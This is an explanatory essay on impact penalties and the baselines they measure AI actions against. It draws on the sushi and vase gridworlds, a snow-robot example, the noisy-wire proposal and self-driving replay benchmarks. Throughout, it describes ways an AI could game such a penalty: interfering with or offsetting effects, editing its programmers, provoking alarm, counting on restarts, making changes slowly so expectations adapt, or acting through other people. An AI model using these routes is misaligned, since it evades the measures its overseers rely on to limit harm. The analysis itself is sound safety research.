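# Predicting what other people and agents would do if an AI stayed idle, in penalties on AI impact

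## Why an impact baseline has to predict other people

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's reward, in proportion to how far the AI's actions move the world from a reference point called the baseline. The baseline is usually the world in which the AI did nothing. People in that world would still act, and some might notice that the AI is idle and respond, so calculating the penalty requires predicting what they would have done.

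Impact penalties come from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer who writes the reward can rarely include everything that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest route. If the reward covers only speed, the agent breaks the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but would also have to add one for everything else the agent might damage. A general penalty on change avoids the need to list these things. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add a reason to expect this to work at least roughly. People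 have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a machine that changes little will respect many wishes that nobody wrote down.

Some of the earlier work dealt with larger accidents. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a very powerful AI with the goal of filtering spam could meet that goal by shutting down the internet. They hoped that a general demand for low impact would make even a careless goal safe, because the AI would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave the world alone.

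### The penalised reward

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent the following total at every time step:

r − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

A state here is a full description of the environment at one moment. The first term, r, is the ordinary task reward for the agent's latest action. The deviation measure, d, expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline state as a number. The weight β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. A good β makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the benefit of saving a second or two by going through it, while keeping the penalty for breaking eggs smaller than the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking them.

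Nobody has a principled way of choosing β. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent begins to do something useful. She called this ad hoc and warned that too large a step could skip the range in which the agent is both useful and careful. Armstrong and Levinstein write the same trade-off as u − μR and add that the task term u should have an upper bound, while the penalty R should not. Otherwise a sufficiently large success at the task could outweigh any amount of impact.

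The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose, measures how much harder each possible state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, and averages the losses. Attainable utility does something similar with a set of goals instead of states. All of these measures take the baseline as given, so a better measure can't correct a wrong baseline.

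Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list three things an AI needs to judge its own impact: a default world, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts what an action will lead to. Their main worry about the model is chaos, of which the weather is the standard example. People pose a different difficulty, because their behaviour can depend on whether they know the AI is idle.

### Three baselines and two bad incentives

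The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the designers switched the agent on. It works well when the agent is the only thing that moves. To show what happens when other things move too, Krakovna and colleagues built a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant as a gridworld, a small board of squares on which the agent takes one step at a time. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

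An agent without any penalty has no reason to care about the sushi. With the starting-state baseline it acquires one. Eaten sushi is a departure from the starting state whoever ate it, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish away from the human. This is interference: stopping changes that other agents or nature would have made, in order to lower the penalty. On a scale where 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with this baseline. The agent with no penalty at all scored 0.8. A safety measure had made the agent worse. (The simple get-back-to-the-start measure did not cause interference, but only because the layout of the board made the starting state impossible to recover whatever the agent did, which left the penalty stuck at its maximum.)

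The inaction baseline removes the incentive. It is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a gridworld, the designers compute it by having the agent repeatedly take a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for the sushi being eaten. Every penalty with this baseline came close to the best possible score. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's username on the forum LessWrong) describes the baseline's general purpose, which is to represent what happens by default and filter out effects that the agent did not cause.

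A second gridworld shows where the inaction baseline fails. The belt now carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline nobody takes it off, so the vase breaks. An intact vase is a deviation from that baseline, so the agent is penalized at every remaining step. The agent scores highest by taking the vase off, collecting the 50 points, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call it offsetting when an agent undoes its own useful effect to return to the baseline. Most of the penalties that applied to lifting the vase led to offsetting. Penalties that counted only irreversible losses did not, because the agent could always put the vase back, and lifting it therefore incurred no penalty.

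Offsetting can do more damage when people are involved. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent may cause severe harm by trying to reverse a change it made long ago, because other people may since have made decisions that depend on the change.

The stepwise inaction baseline is meant to prevent offsetting. It is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one. Once the vase is off the belt, that becomes the default, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties did well on the vase test with this baseline. Designers usually combine it with inaction rollouts, simulated futures in which the agent stays idle from a given state on, so that slow consequences still count. In 2018 the stepwise baseline looked like the best option. Krakovna told AXRP that she had since changed her mind, because some offsetting is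 good. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping ought to close it again, but with a stepwise baseline an open door becomes the default as soon as the agent has opened it.

The inaction baseline in the sushi experiment already relies on a prediction about a person. It gives the right answer because it includes a human who eats the dish when it arrives. Krakovna and colleagues obtained the outcome of each no-op from a perfect model of the environment, and their human follows one fixed rule regardless of what the agent does, so the prediction took no effort and was always correct. Predicting people outside a gridworld takes effort and can go wrong, because they see what the machine is doing and adjust.

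Those adjustments also bring back the risk of interference. A penalty measured against an inaction baseline ignores changes that other people would have made anyway, but it counts changes they make because the agent acted. The wiki article *low impact* describes an extreme case in which an AGI (artificial general intelligence) edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. The programmers' response to the AI's work counts as a departure from the baseline, so the AI can reduce its penalty by removing that response.

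### Idle for a moment, idle all along, never built

Krakovna said on AXRP that toy environments usually have a clear no-op, but that doing nothing is less well defined in the real world. "Doing nothing" can refer to at least three different situations, and people would behave differently in each.

In the stepwise baseline, the AI is idle for one step in the middle of whatever it was doing. A cleaning robot would pause briefly, but a car on a winding road would crash. Krakovna and colleagues note the odd result that the agent driving the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the baseline contains a wrecked car. Lindner and colleagues conclude from similar driving cases that inaction is not always a safe baseline. Even the prediction of a crash assumes that no passenger would grab the wheel. Most bystanders who see a machine hesitate for a second will expect it to carry on,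 so they will do nothing.

The baseline can instead be a world in which the AI was deployed but has been idle since the start. A footnote in Lindner and colleagues separates this from the case in which nobody deployed the AI, because the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. People may wait for the machine to act, press its buttons, or call the seller. Their response will also change over time, from annoyance after ten minutes to treating the machine as scrap after a year. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that if an agent works without a break, the world in which it had always been idle drifts further and further from the actual one, until comparing them hardly seems relevant.

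Finally, the baseline could be a world in which nobody ever built the AI. People in that world have no machine to wait for or repair, and will have made other arrangements, perhaps long ago.

Armstrong and Levinstein come close to this third case. Their baseline is the world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. To give that event some probability, they imagine that the signal to switch on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The chance has to be tiny because people who build an AI will want to use it. In the baseline world, then, the designers flipped the switch, were almost certain that it would work, and saw nothing happen. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that the designers would doubt their probability estimates and would likely try again. Taken literally, this baseline has the AI compare the world in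 which it is running with a world in which it starts running slightly later.

Part of the proposed answer is to put the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is active. The box is meant to keep the world where the AI is active similar to the world where it is idle, while the penalty is meant to restrain the AI. Armstrong's post *Reduced impact AI* also proposes giving the AI some privacy, because if the press films the switching-on and people tweet about it, everybody knows whether it worked. This may be enough for a program that sends out one answer, but it doesn't help with a machine that works in the street, where people can see whether it is active.

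### The robot and the neighbour

Suppose a robot clears snow from a path that several households share and need by eight in the morning. When the robot goes out, it always finishes in time, and one neighbour sees it working and stays indoors. If the robot stays idle, this neighbour shovels the path clear himself with probability q, the takeover probability.

The probability that the path is clear by eight is 1 with the robot at work and q in the baseline. Measured on this fact alone, the robot's impact is the difference, 1 − q. That impact is 0.1 if the neighbour is reliable and q is 0.9, but 0.9 if he seldom bothers and q is 0.1.

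On both mornings, the robot clears the same snow from the same path at the same hour while the man sits in his kitchen. The impact is nevertheless nine times as large on one morning as on the other, only because the prediction of what the man would do if the robot stayed idle is different.

This is a very small version of a measure that Armstrong and Levinstein propose. They would describe the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty would be the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. With one yes-or-no variable, their formula reduces to 1 − q. The choice of variable matters a good deal. The robot changes the probability that the neighbour spends his morning shovelling from q to 0, so its impact on that variable is q, which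 is largest when its impact on the path is smallest.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for clearing the path and nothing for staying in its shed, and β is 1. When q is 0.9, the neighbour would probably have cleared the path anyway, and clearing it gives the robot a penalised reward of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it goes out. When q is 0.1, probably nobody else will come, but clearing the path gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the robot stays in and leaves the path under snow. A higher reward or a lower β would send it out in both cases, but the penalty would still be larger when people need the robot more.

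On any given morning, the neighbour either would or would not have come out, so the robot's true impact on the path that day is 0 or 1, and 1 − q is an average over many mornings. Krakovna described the same problem on AXRP with a human who walks in and eats the sushi with probability 10%. If the human was going to walk in, the agent should leave the sushi for him; otherwise, destroying it is a side effect like any other. The right comparison is therefore with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over occasions. She tentatively suggested fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, so that the human either walks in during both runs or stays away during both. She did not find this satisfying, because it is unclear what would replace the seed in the real world.

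When q is 1, the impact is 0. The article *low impact* describes two AGIs that share a task, each ready to take over all of it if the other fails. Each can reason that the task would have been done without it, so each counts itself as having almost no impact, though together they may have an enormous one. The article credits Stuart Armstrong with this observation. Two snow robots on one path would likewise both score zero, even though the path might stay buried if neither were there.

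The three kinds of idleness give three different values of q for the same neighbour. If the robot stops for a second halfway along the path, he doesn't step in, and q is close to 0. If it has been standing by the gate since dawn, he may wait until half past seven and try the power button before looking for the shovel, perhaps too late. If nobody had ever bought a robot, he might have cleared the path every winter for twenty years, and 0.9 would be a fair guess. A designer therefore has to specify which kind of idleness the baseline uses before the robot's impact is defined.

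Designers can set q, or try to do without it, in several ways. They can look for a baseline so ordinary that it would surprise nobody, which leaves people with no breakdown to react to. They can replay what bystanders did while the AI was acting, which keeps the neighbour in his kitchen and sets q to 0, or let the bystanders choose again knowing that the AI is idle. With a stepwise baseline, they can limit the comparison to the latest action, so that people's responses to everything earlier appear on both sides. They can train a model on records of human behaviour and take q from its forecasts. If they trust no single forecast, they can assume the most helpful neighbour, the least helpful one, or a range in between.

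## Choosing a baseline in which nobody is surprised

People are easiest to predict when they have no reason to do anything unusual. Past winters are a good guide to how a neighbour will behave if she has never had a snow robot to rely on, but not if she has just found that her robot has stopped working. This is the argument for a baseline that gives people nothing to react to, since their ordinary behaviour is then the right prediction.

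In the comments on her post about baselines, Vika describes inaction similarly. A reader asked whether a baseline in which a pedestrian dies should count as a bad one. She replied that a baseline isn't meant to describe what should happen and, citing Armstrong and Levinstein, compared it to a world in which nobody deployed the agent. Their baseline isn't quite that world, though, because in it the AI fails to start and people had expected it to work.

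### A wire, a box and a stand-in

Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the switch-on signal gets through the noisy wire, and ¬X for the event that noise blocks it. The penalty compares probabilities given X with probabilities given ¬X. Probabilities given ¬X don't depend on how rare ¬X is, so the designers can have an AI that almost always starts and still compare the world in which it starts with one in which it doesn't.

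Noise in a tube of gas is also unrelated to the weather, the stock market or the designers' plans. Worlds with ¬X are therefore just like worlds with X until the moment the AI is due to be switched on. Any later difference arises because the AI is running or because people have noticed whether it is.

The sealed box is meant to keep people from noticing whether the AI is on. The variables chosen to describe the world shouldn't reveal this either. The designers have to leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, which would immediately show whether it was on, but they can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

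This gets harder once the AI produces something. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done anything, which could affect later AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. Every action might then have a large impact, and no weight on the penalty would let the AI have only a small one. They suggest also putting something else in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a program that picks random messages from the internet. If the AI fails to start, this stand-in sends a message instead. People outside receive a message either way and have no reason to think anything went wrong.

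With a stand-in, however, the AI gets the lowest penalty by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which would make it useless. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by assuming success in both of the worlds being compared. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, the stand-in would have picked one at random, and the owners later announce whether the recommended stock did best. The AI then compares a world in which it picked the winner with a world in which the stand-in did so by luck, a 1 in 1,000 chance. Picking the winner adds nothing to the penalty, because both worlds already include that success, but the AI is still penalized for any other change it makes to the world.

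This is the most convincing version of a baseline without surprises, but it depends on keeping the AI in a box with one narrow output channel. The equivalent for the snow robot would be to hire the neighbour to shovel whenever the robot fails to start. That would set q to 1, but only because the designers had arranged what the neighbour would do instead of predicting it.

### Why a failed start alarms people

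Without a stand-in, people in the baseline flip the switch and see nothing happen. The footnote in which Armstrong and Levinstein admit that people would then question their probability estimates describes a perfectly rational response. Suppose the designers put the chance of sabotage at 1 in 10,000 and the chance of noise in the wire at 1 in 1,000,000, and that either would stop the AI. After a failed start, the probability of sabotage is

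0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.99.

Sabotage was a remote possibility before they flipped the switch, and now it is almost certain. Any sensible person would investigate.

The AI's baseline is ¬X by definition, so it supposes that noise blocked the signal, and in nearly all such worlds there is no saboteur. But the people in those worlds don't know that, and they will call security, question the staff and perhaps close the building. The baseline includes all of this, so an uneventful day in the actual world counts as a deviation, and the AI could lower its penalty by giving people a reason to hunt for a saboteur. Making the wire more reliable makes the alarm worse, because noise becomes a less likely explanation.

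Armstrong and Levinstein point to a possible repair in the same footnote. The designers put a gate in front of the wire. The gate randomly lets the signal through to the wire 99 times in 100, and the wire then works as before. People can't tell whether the gate or the wire stopped a signal, though the AI may know the difference. The AI still uses ¬X, a failure of the wire, as its baseline.

People who see a failed start will now blame the gate. If the wire fails with probability ε, the chance that the gate was responsible is about 1 − 100ε, or 99.99% when ε is one in a million. In the world where the wire failed, people therefore behave as they would if the gate had stopped the signal, which they knew all along happens once in a hundred starts. The gate also prevents the sabotage scare. Sabotage has a probability of 1 in 10,000, while the gate stops the signal 1 time in 100, so after a failed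 start the probability of sabotage is only about 1%.

A failure that happens once in a hundred starts is also likely enough to plan for. The designers can take out insurance and commit in advance not to press the switch again at once. If the start fails, they then have to leave the AI off for as long as the baseline is supposed to run. That may be acceptable when the AI is a program that answers one question, but hardly when it is a product that a company has spent years on. The technicians must also never find out which part blocked the signal, and designers can't use the method if a failed start would be dangerous.

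It isn't obvious what the wire adds to an impact penalty once the gate is there. The gate alone provides a random failure that alarms nobody, and we would still lose one start in a hundred. The AI would have to reason about an event with a probability of 1% instead of one in a million.

### Switching the AI on again

People who aren't surprised by a failed start may still try again. Suppose the owner of the snow robot would restart it with probability r, early enough for it to finish by eight, and nobody else would clear the path. If the restarted robot clears the path, the path is clear with probability r in the baseline, and the robot's impact on it is 1 − r. This is the same formula as for the helpful neighbour, except that the restarted robot replaces the neighbour. If r is 0.95, the impact is 0.05.

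Harm is discounted in the same way. If an AI would seize a power station as soon as it started, then in the baseline it would probably seize the station five minutes later. The seizure hardly counts as the AI's impact unless the deviation measure is sensitive to that five-minute delay.

Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline as a world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. This would seem to exclude restarts, but it requires every attempt to start the AI to fail. If noise blocks one signal in a million, it blocks two in a row once in a trillion, and after the third failure no engineer would still think noise was the cause.

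Their footnote suggests that designers could stop the AI from taking restarts into account by adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, a post on a different subject. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that have no contact but can predict each other's choices. In the post's example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either one item of the kind it values or ten of the kind the other values. Since they reason identically, each expects the other to choose as it does, and both do best by producing for the other. To break up this arrangement, the post replaces Clippy's utility p with

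p′ = p − E(p | ¬X),

where E(p | ¬X) is the utility to expect if Clippy never starts. Stapley can't know whether Clippy exists, so it would make the ten paperclips anyway, and cooperation is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. Making one paperclip itself is worth 1 − 0 = 1, so Clippy stops cooperating.

The subtraction cancels whatever would have arrived without Clippy. It doesn't remove restarts, because a restarted Clippy is part of what would happen given ¬X. Used unchanged, the subtraction would cancel most of the AI's credit for its task, since a restarted AI would probably have done the task too. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the necessary adaptation outside the scope of their paper. A commenter on *Acausal trade barriers* objected that the method moves the difficulty of defining "I" into the definition of the event X. Restarts illustrate this, because somebody has to decide whether "the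 AI" still counts as off if the same program is started a second time.

People might also conclude that the design doesn't work and try a variant. This is much more plausible than what an inaction baseline is usually taken to involve, where the AI does nothing and everyone gives up on AI. A variant with a similar penalty would have to run a similar simulation, in which it does nothing and people then modify and restart it. The modified version would then simulate the same thing. It is unclear where this regress would end, or with what result.

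The snow robot example shows why the end matters. Suppose its reward is still 0.5 and β is still 1, and that after every failed start the owner tries again, with the same robot or a variant, with probability 0.95. If the robot predicts that its successor would clear the path, its impact is 0.05 and its penalised reward is 0.45, so it goes out. If it predicts that its successor would stay in the shed, the path remains buried in the baseline, so its impact is 1, its penalised reward is −0.5, and it stays in too. Every successor faces the same calculation, so it is consistent to predict either that all of them clear the path or that none do. A longer simulation therefore can't settle which prediction is right.

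If the owner gives up after a known number of attempts, the last robot has no successor, so it faces the full penalty and stays in. The robot before it can work this out and stays in too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier robot, so the penalty regains its full strength even for the first.

In practice, people are more likely to give up on the design than on the task, and might switch to a completely different kind of AI. If that AI has no impact penalty, any damage it would do becomes part of the baseline, and the original AI could do similar damage with a smaller penalty. The reduction would be small with a deviation measure that tracks many details, because two different AIs are unlikely to damage the same things on the same day. A stepwise baseline seems to avoid the regress, since it replaces only the AI's latest action.

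### Conditioning on idleness and causing it

A designer can predict what would happen if an AI stayed idle by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning keeps only the possible worlds in which the AI is idle, weighted by their probabilities. Intervening directly changes the one fact of whether the AI is idle and cuts its links to whatever would normally have caused it.

In the sabotage example, if the designers condition on the AI being idle for whatever reason, 99% of the baseline consists of worlds with a saboteur. The saboteur may also have stolen the designs, in which case the absence of a theft would count as part of a working AI's impact. If the designers instead intervene to make the AI idle, the probability of sabotage stays at 1 in 10,000, because forcing the AI to be idle is no evidence that somebody else wanted it idle.

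Armstrong and Levinstein mention in another footnote that a counterfactual supposition may be better for anyone interested in what switching on the AI causes rather than what it is evidence of. They use ordinary conditioning for simplicity. This is fairly safe because they condition on noise in the wire, which is not evidence of sabotage, rather than on idleness in general.

Intervening removes the saboteur from the baseline, but people there are still alarmed, because they see an idle machine and conclude that somebody tampered with it. To prevent this, the designer would also have to intervene on their beliefs, and the baseline would then contain people who see an idle machine and think it is working.

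Another problem arises when the AI has already seen evidence of its own activity, such as records from a week of work. If it supposes that it was never on but keeps the records, it has to explain them some other way, perhaps by a forger or a second machine, and a world with a forger in it is a strange baseline. It could instead ignore the records and look for the most similar ordinary world in which it was off, but then the designer has to specify what counts as similar.

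Armstrong and Levinstein run into this problem with two AIs, Alice and Bob, that must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other, and each has to keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is off. One correct coordinate isn't enough to hit the asteroid, so each counts as having a low impact, although together they save the planet. This works only while neither can observe the other. If they are robots that can meet, each has to act as if the other were off even when it can see the other running. They would need complicated explanations for what they saw, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

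*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. It faces a related difficulty, because a published forecast can change the event it predicts, such as the result of an election. Users could therefore ask how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. This assumption can be false, but it mustn't contradict itself or the data the system learned from.

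The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and training can't favour one answer over another. Bengio and colleagues fear that a system with this freedom could choose answers that steer events. They also recommend rejecting questions whose premise is possible but extremely improbable, especially where harm could result, partly because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

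That advice fits badly with the noisy wire. The rarity of ¬X is harmless if the AI calculates conditional probabilities exactly, but a trained predictor can only approximate them. Bengio and colleagues might have the system refuse a premise as unlikely as a one-in-a-million failure. A gate failure that happens once in a hundred starts would be easier to accept as a premise.

### What people expected the AI to do

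A rival proposal replaces the idle baseline with whatever people expected the AI to do. It comes from a debate about what people mean when they call something impactful, in which driving was the main example. If the baseline is that every driver does nothing at the wheel, cars crash and everybody sits in a huge traffic jam. Compared with that, every driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on everybody else. Most people would think that normal driving has almost no impact, and that a driver who passed out and caused a crash would have a lot. A baseline of expected behaviour gives both of these answers.

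A baseline in which nobody is surprised agrees with a baseline of inaction in many everyday cases. A bus passenger doesn't expect any particular stranger to steal his wallet, so a theft counts as an impact whether we compare it with the stranger doing nothing or with the stranger doing what the passenger expected.

Starting the idleness earlier avoids the crash in the driving example, because the driver never leaves the garage. But if every driver stays at home, the roads in the baseline are permanently empty. Compared with that baseline, other people's cars have a constant impact on anyone driving to work, because without them he could do 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's idleness should begin, since people have no equivalent of the start of a training run.

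The proposal removes q from the snow robot example. The neighbour expects the robot to clear the path, so the path is clear in the baseline. Clearing it has an impact of 0, and staying in the shed has an impact of 1. This avoids the odd result that the penalty is largest where people need the robot most.

But the course of events people expected is also a counterfactual, because somebody has to model it. This takes a lot of information from people, who may find it hard to provide. They may not even have a definite expectation. A woman surprised by a colleague's behaviour, for example, may also feel that she should have seen it coming. Supporters of the idea admit they know no clear way to write it in code, and they offer it mainly as an account of human judgement, without claiming that it would make a good penalty. Vika similarly pointed out that baselines describing what should happen usually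 require people to supply information about each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

Expectations also adapt. If the robot piles its snow against the neighbour's hedge every morning, by February he will expect it to, and the damage to the hedge will no longer add to the penalty. An AI that introduced its changes slowly enough could have a large impact and avoid much of the penalty.

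In the discussion under Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using its choice, instead of a no-op, as the default at each step. This would build normal behaviour into the baseline without asking anyone what they expected. For a car, the policy could be a simple program that stays in its lane and keeps its distance. The other drivers in the baseline would then be responding to an ordinary, competently driven car, and designers can observe how people respond to such cars.

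The designers would still have to decide how much the simple policy can do. If the simple snow robot already clears the path, the real robot incurs no penalty for clearing it. If the simple robot only moves around the yard, the designers again have to predict whether the neighbour would come out.

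## Holding other agents to what they actually did

A fixed-behaviour baseline removes the AI's actions and leaves everyone else's as they were. Designers who use one don't have to predict whether the neighbour would come out, because they assume he stays in his kitchen.

### What a record offers

The first advantage is that nobody has to build a model of human behaviour, because a log of people's movements contains all the behaviour the baseline needs. Two engineers who replay the same log get the same baseline, and anyone can check their work later. If they used a human model, they would first have to agree on one, and the penalty would change every time somebody retrained it.

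A record can also supply the outcomes of chance events, for which Krakovna offered only a simulator's random seed. If the human in the sushi example walks in or stays away for reasons unrelated to the agent, the log already shows what the human would have done had the agent stayed idle.

The baseline also keeps other people's decisions out of the AI's penalty. Suppose a boy sees the snow robot at work, throws a snowball at it, misses and breaks a window. He wouldn't have thrown anything if the robot had stayed in its shed, so an ordinary inaction baseline counts the broken window in the robot's penalty. In the replay, he throws the same snowball at an empty path and the window breaks anyway. The window therefore adds nothing to the robot's penalty, so unlike the AGI that edits its programmers, the robot has no reason to suppress people's responses.

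But the record exists only afterwards, so a robot deciding at six in the morning whether to go out must still predict what the neighbour and the boy will do while it works. That prediction is easier, because the robot can check it against what happens an hour later. Once it goes out, nobody can ever check a prediction of what the neighbour would have done that morning if the robot had stayed in its shed.

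### The stationary scheme

A proposal from 2018, the "stationary iterative" scheme, expresses this in symbols. H is the human and M the machine. The machine's plan is π_M, and ∅ is the plan of doing nothing at every step. The expression π_H | π_M stands for the actions the human would choose after observing the machine carry out its plan. Finally, effects(a, b) is the set of all side effects, immediate and delayed, that occur if the human does a and the machine does b. The machine pays for

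effects(π_H | π_M, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, ∅).

The minus sign removes from the first set every effect that also appears in the second. The human's actions are the same in both terms, so in the second term the human acts as if the machine had carried out its plan, even though the machine does nothing. A responsive baseline would replace the human's actions in the second term with π_H | ∅, the actions the human would choose after seeing the machine idle. In the snowball example, the first set contains the cleared path and the broken window, and the second contains only the window, so the robot is penalized only for the path.

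The word "stationary" refers to the assumption that earlier actions never change which actions are available later or what those actions do. Very few real environments meet this assumption. In the proposal's example, a human and a machine press buttons with harmful effects over many turns, and every button works the same way whatever either of them pressed before. The human can therefore always repeat the recorded actions.

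The subtraction also doesn't depend on why the human acted. If the robot had threatened the boy until he threw the snowball, the window would still break in both terms and the robot would still get no penalty. An AI could therefore cause damage through other people, and stepwise baselines have the same weakness.

### The kitchen and the vase

Assuming that the neighbour would have stayed in his kitchen means setting q to 0, so the robot's impact on the path is always 1, whether the neighbour would almost certainly have come out or has never owned a shovel.

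With the reward of 0.5 and β of 1 used earlier, the robot then stays in its shed no matter what the neighbour is like. Replay overstates the robot's average impact on the path by q, so the error is largest when bystanders are most dependable.

Replay makes the opposite error about the neighbour. He spends the morning indoors in both worlds, so replay finds that the robot has no impact on how he spends it, whereas a responsive baseline gives an impact of q. If the designers add the two variables with equal weight, replay gives 1 + 0 and the responsive baseline gives (1 − q) + q. The totals agree, but replay attributes all of the impact to the path. With the variables and weights used in most deviation measures, the totals won't agree either.

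People who estimate the impact of charitable donations know this mistake well. To find out what one donor added, they ask what the other donors would have given without that donor's gift. Assuming the others would have given the same amounts ignores the possibility that they gave less because that donor had already given.

The second failure is worse because it defeats the scheme's purpose of keeping other people's choices out of the penalty. The machine pushes a vase to the left, which brings it within the human's reach, and the human then decides to break it. When the designers replay the human's action without the machine's push, the vase is still out of reach and nothing breaks. The broken vase therefore appears only in the first set, and the machine is penalized for the human's decision.

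It isn't even clear what the human does in that replay. If the record consists of bodily movements, the human swings at empty air or hits whatever is standing there. If the record contains the act of breaking the vase, the simulator has to carry out something impossible. Much of what people do around a useful AI similarly depends on something the AI did first, such as signing a letter it drafted or unpacking a box it delivered. The proposal's remedy is to compare the two courses of events one step at a time, which leads to the stepwise baselines.

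### Replayed traffic and reacting traffic

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation face the same choice. They take a recording of real traffic and replace one driver with a planner, a program that chooses the car's path. The planner won't drive exactly as the person did, so the engineers have to decide whether the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner.

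The driving benchmark nuPlan can either replay other vehicles' recorded movements or have the vehicles react. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the reacting mode, each vehicle follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed using a fixed formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both modes, because the benchmark's designers found them often uncooperative and hard to model.

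The obvious defect of replay here is that the other traffic can't react. A recorded car drives straight into a test car that wasn't there when the recording was made. According to *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper to describe the benchmark, earlier work had shown that this defect causes most interventions in such simulations.

The scores below combine collisions, progress, speed and comfort on a scale up to 100. The two sources used different sets of scenes, so scores are comparable only within a source.

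| What drives the test car | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight line at constant speed | 32 | 37 | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| The Intelligent Driver Model | 73 | 76 | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| Raster, a learned planner | 47 | 46 | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| UrbanDriver, a learned planner | 68 | 67 | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| Diffusion Planner, a learned planner | 90 | 83 | *CaRL* (2025) |
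| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | *CaRL* |
| The recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 | *CaRL* |

For the first four planners, the choice changes no score by more than five points and leaves their order the same. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that the Intelligent Driver Model may also have an unfair advantage when the traffic around it follows a similar model.

The later results differ more. Diffusion Planner loses seven points when the traffic reacts. *CaRL* attributes such losses to training, since planners that imitate human drivers learn from recorded traffic that never responds to them. The recorded human path drops from scoring above both learned planners to scoring below both. That path was a good response to the traffic on the day it was recorded, but like the neighbour in the snow replay, a car that repeats it doesn't respond when others behave differently.

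But part of that fall may come from the quality of the simulated drivers. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the fixed formula with vehicles that had learned to react from recorded driving. On a random set of scenes, the recorded human path scored 75.9 among the formula's vehicles and 94.3 among the learned ones. At junctions the formula's vehicles would force their way through where a person would yield. (The new simulation also replays the vehicles that interact least with the test car, which probably helps a recorded path a little.)

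The choice between two kinds of reacting traffic also changed the ranking. On a set of hard scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat the learned planner PlanTF by 75.2 to 60.3 when the formula drove the other vehicles, but lost by 67.3 to 73.4 when a learned model drove them. This somewhat strengthens the case for replay, because letting bystanders react improves a baseline only if the designers model those reactions decently, and a poor model can distort the result more than replay does.

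But these tests probably make replay look better than it would be as a baseline for an impact penalty. A competent planner stays fairly close to what the human driver did, while an AI that does nothing may depart from the record completely, which makes the recorded behaviour of everyone around it a much worse prediction of how they would act.

### Reconstructed crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has simulated what its software would have done in fatal crashes, keeping other road users' behaviour fixed. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and kept the 72 that suited the software's maps and speed limits. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle had moved, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers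 then replaced one driver at a time with the Waymo software, in 91 roles: 52 initiators, whose unexpected moves led to the crashes, and 39 responders, who had to react.

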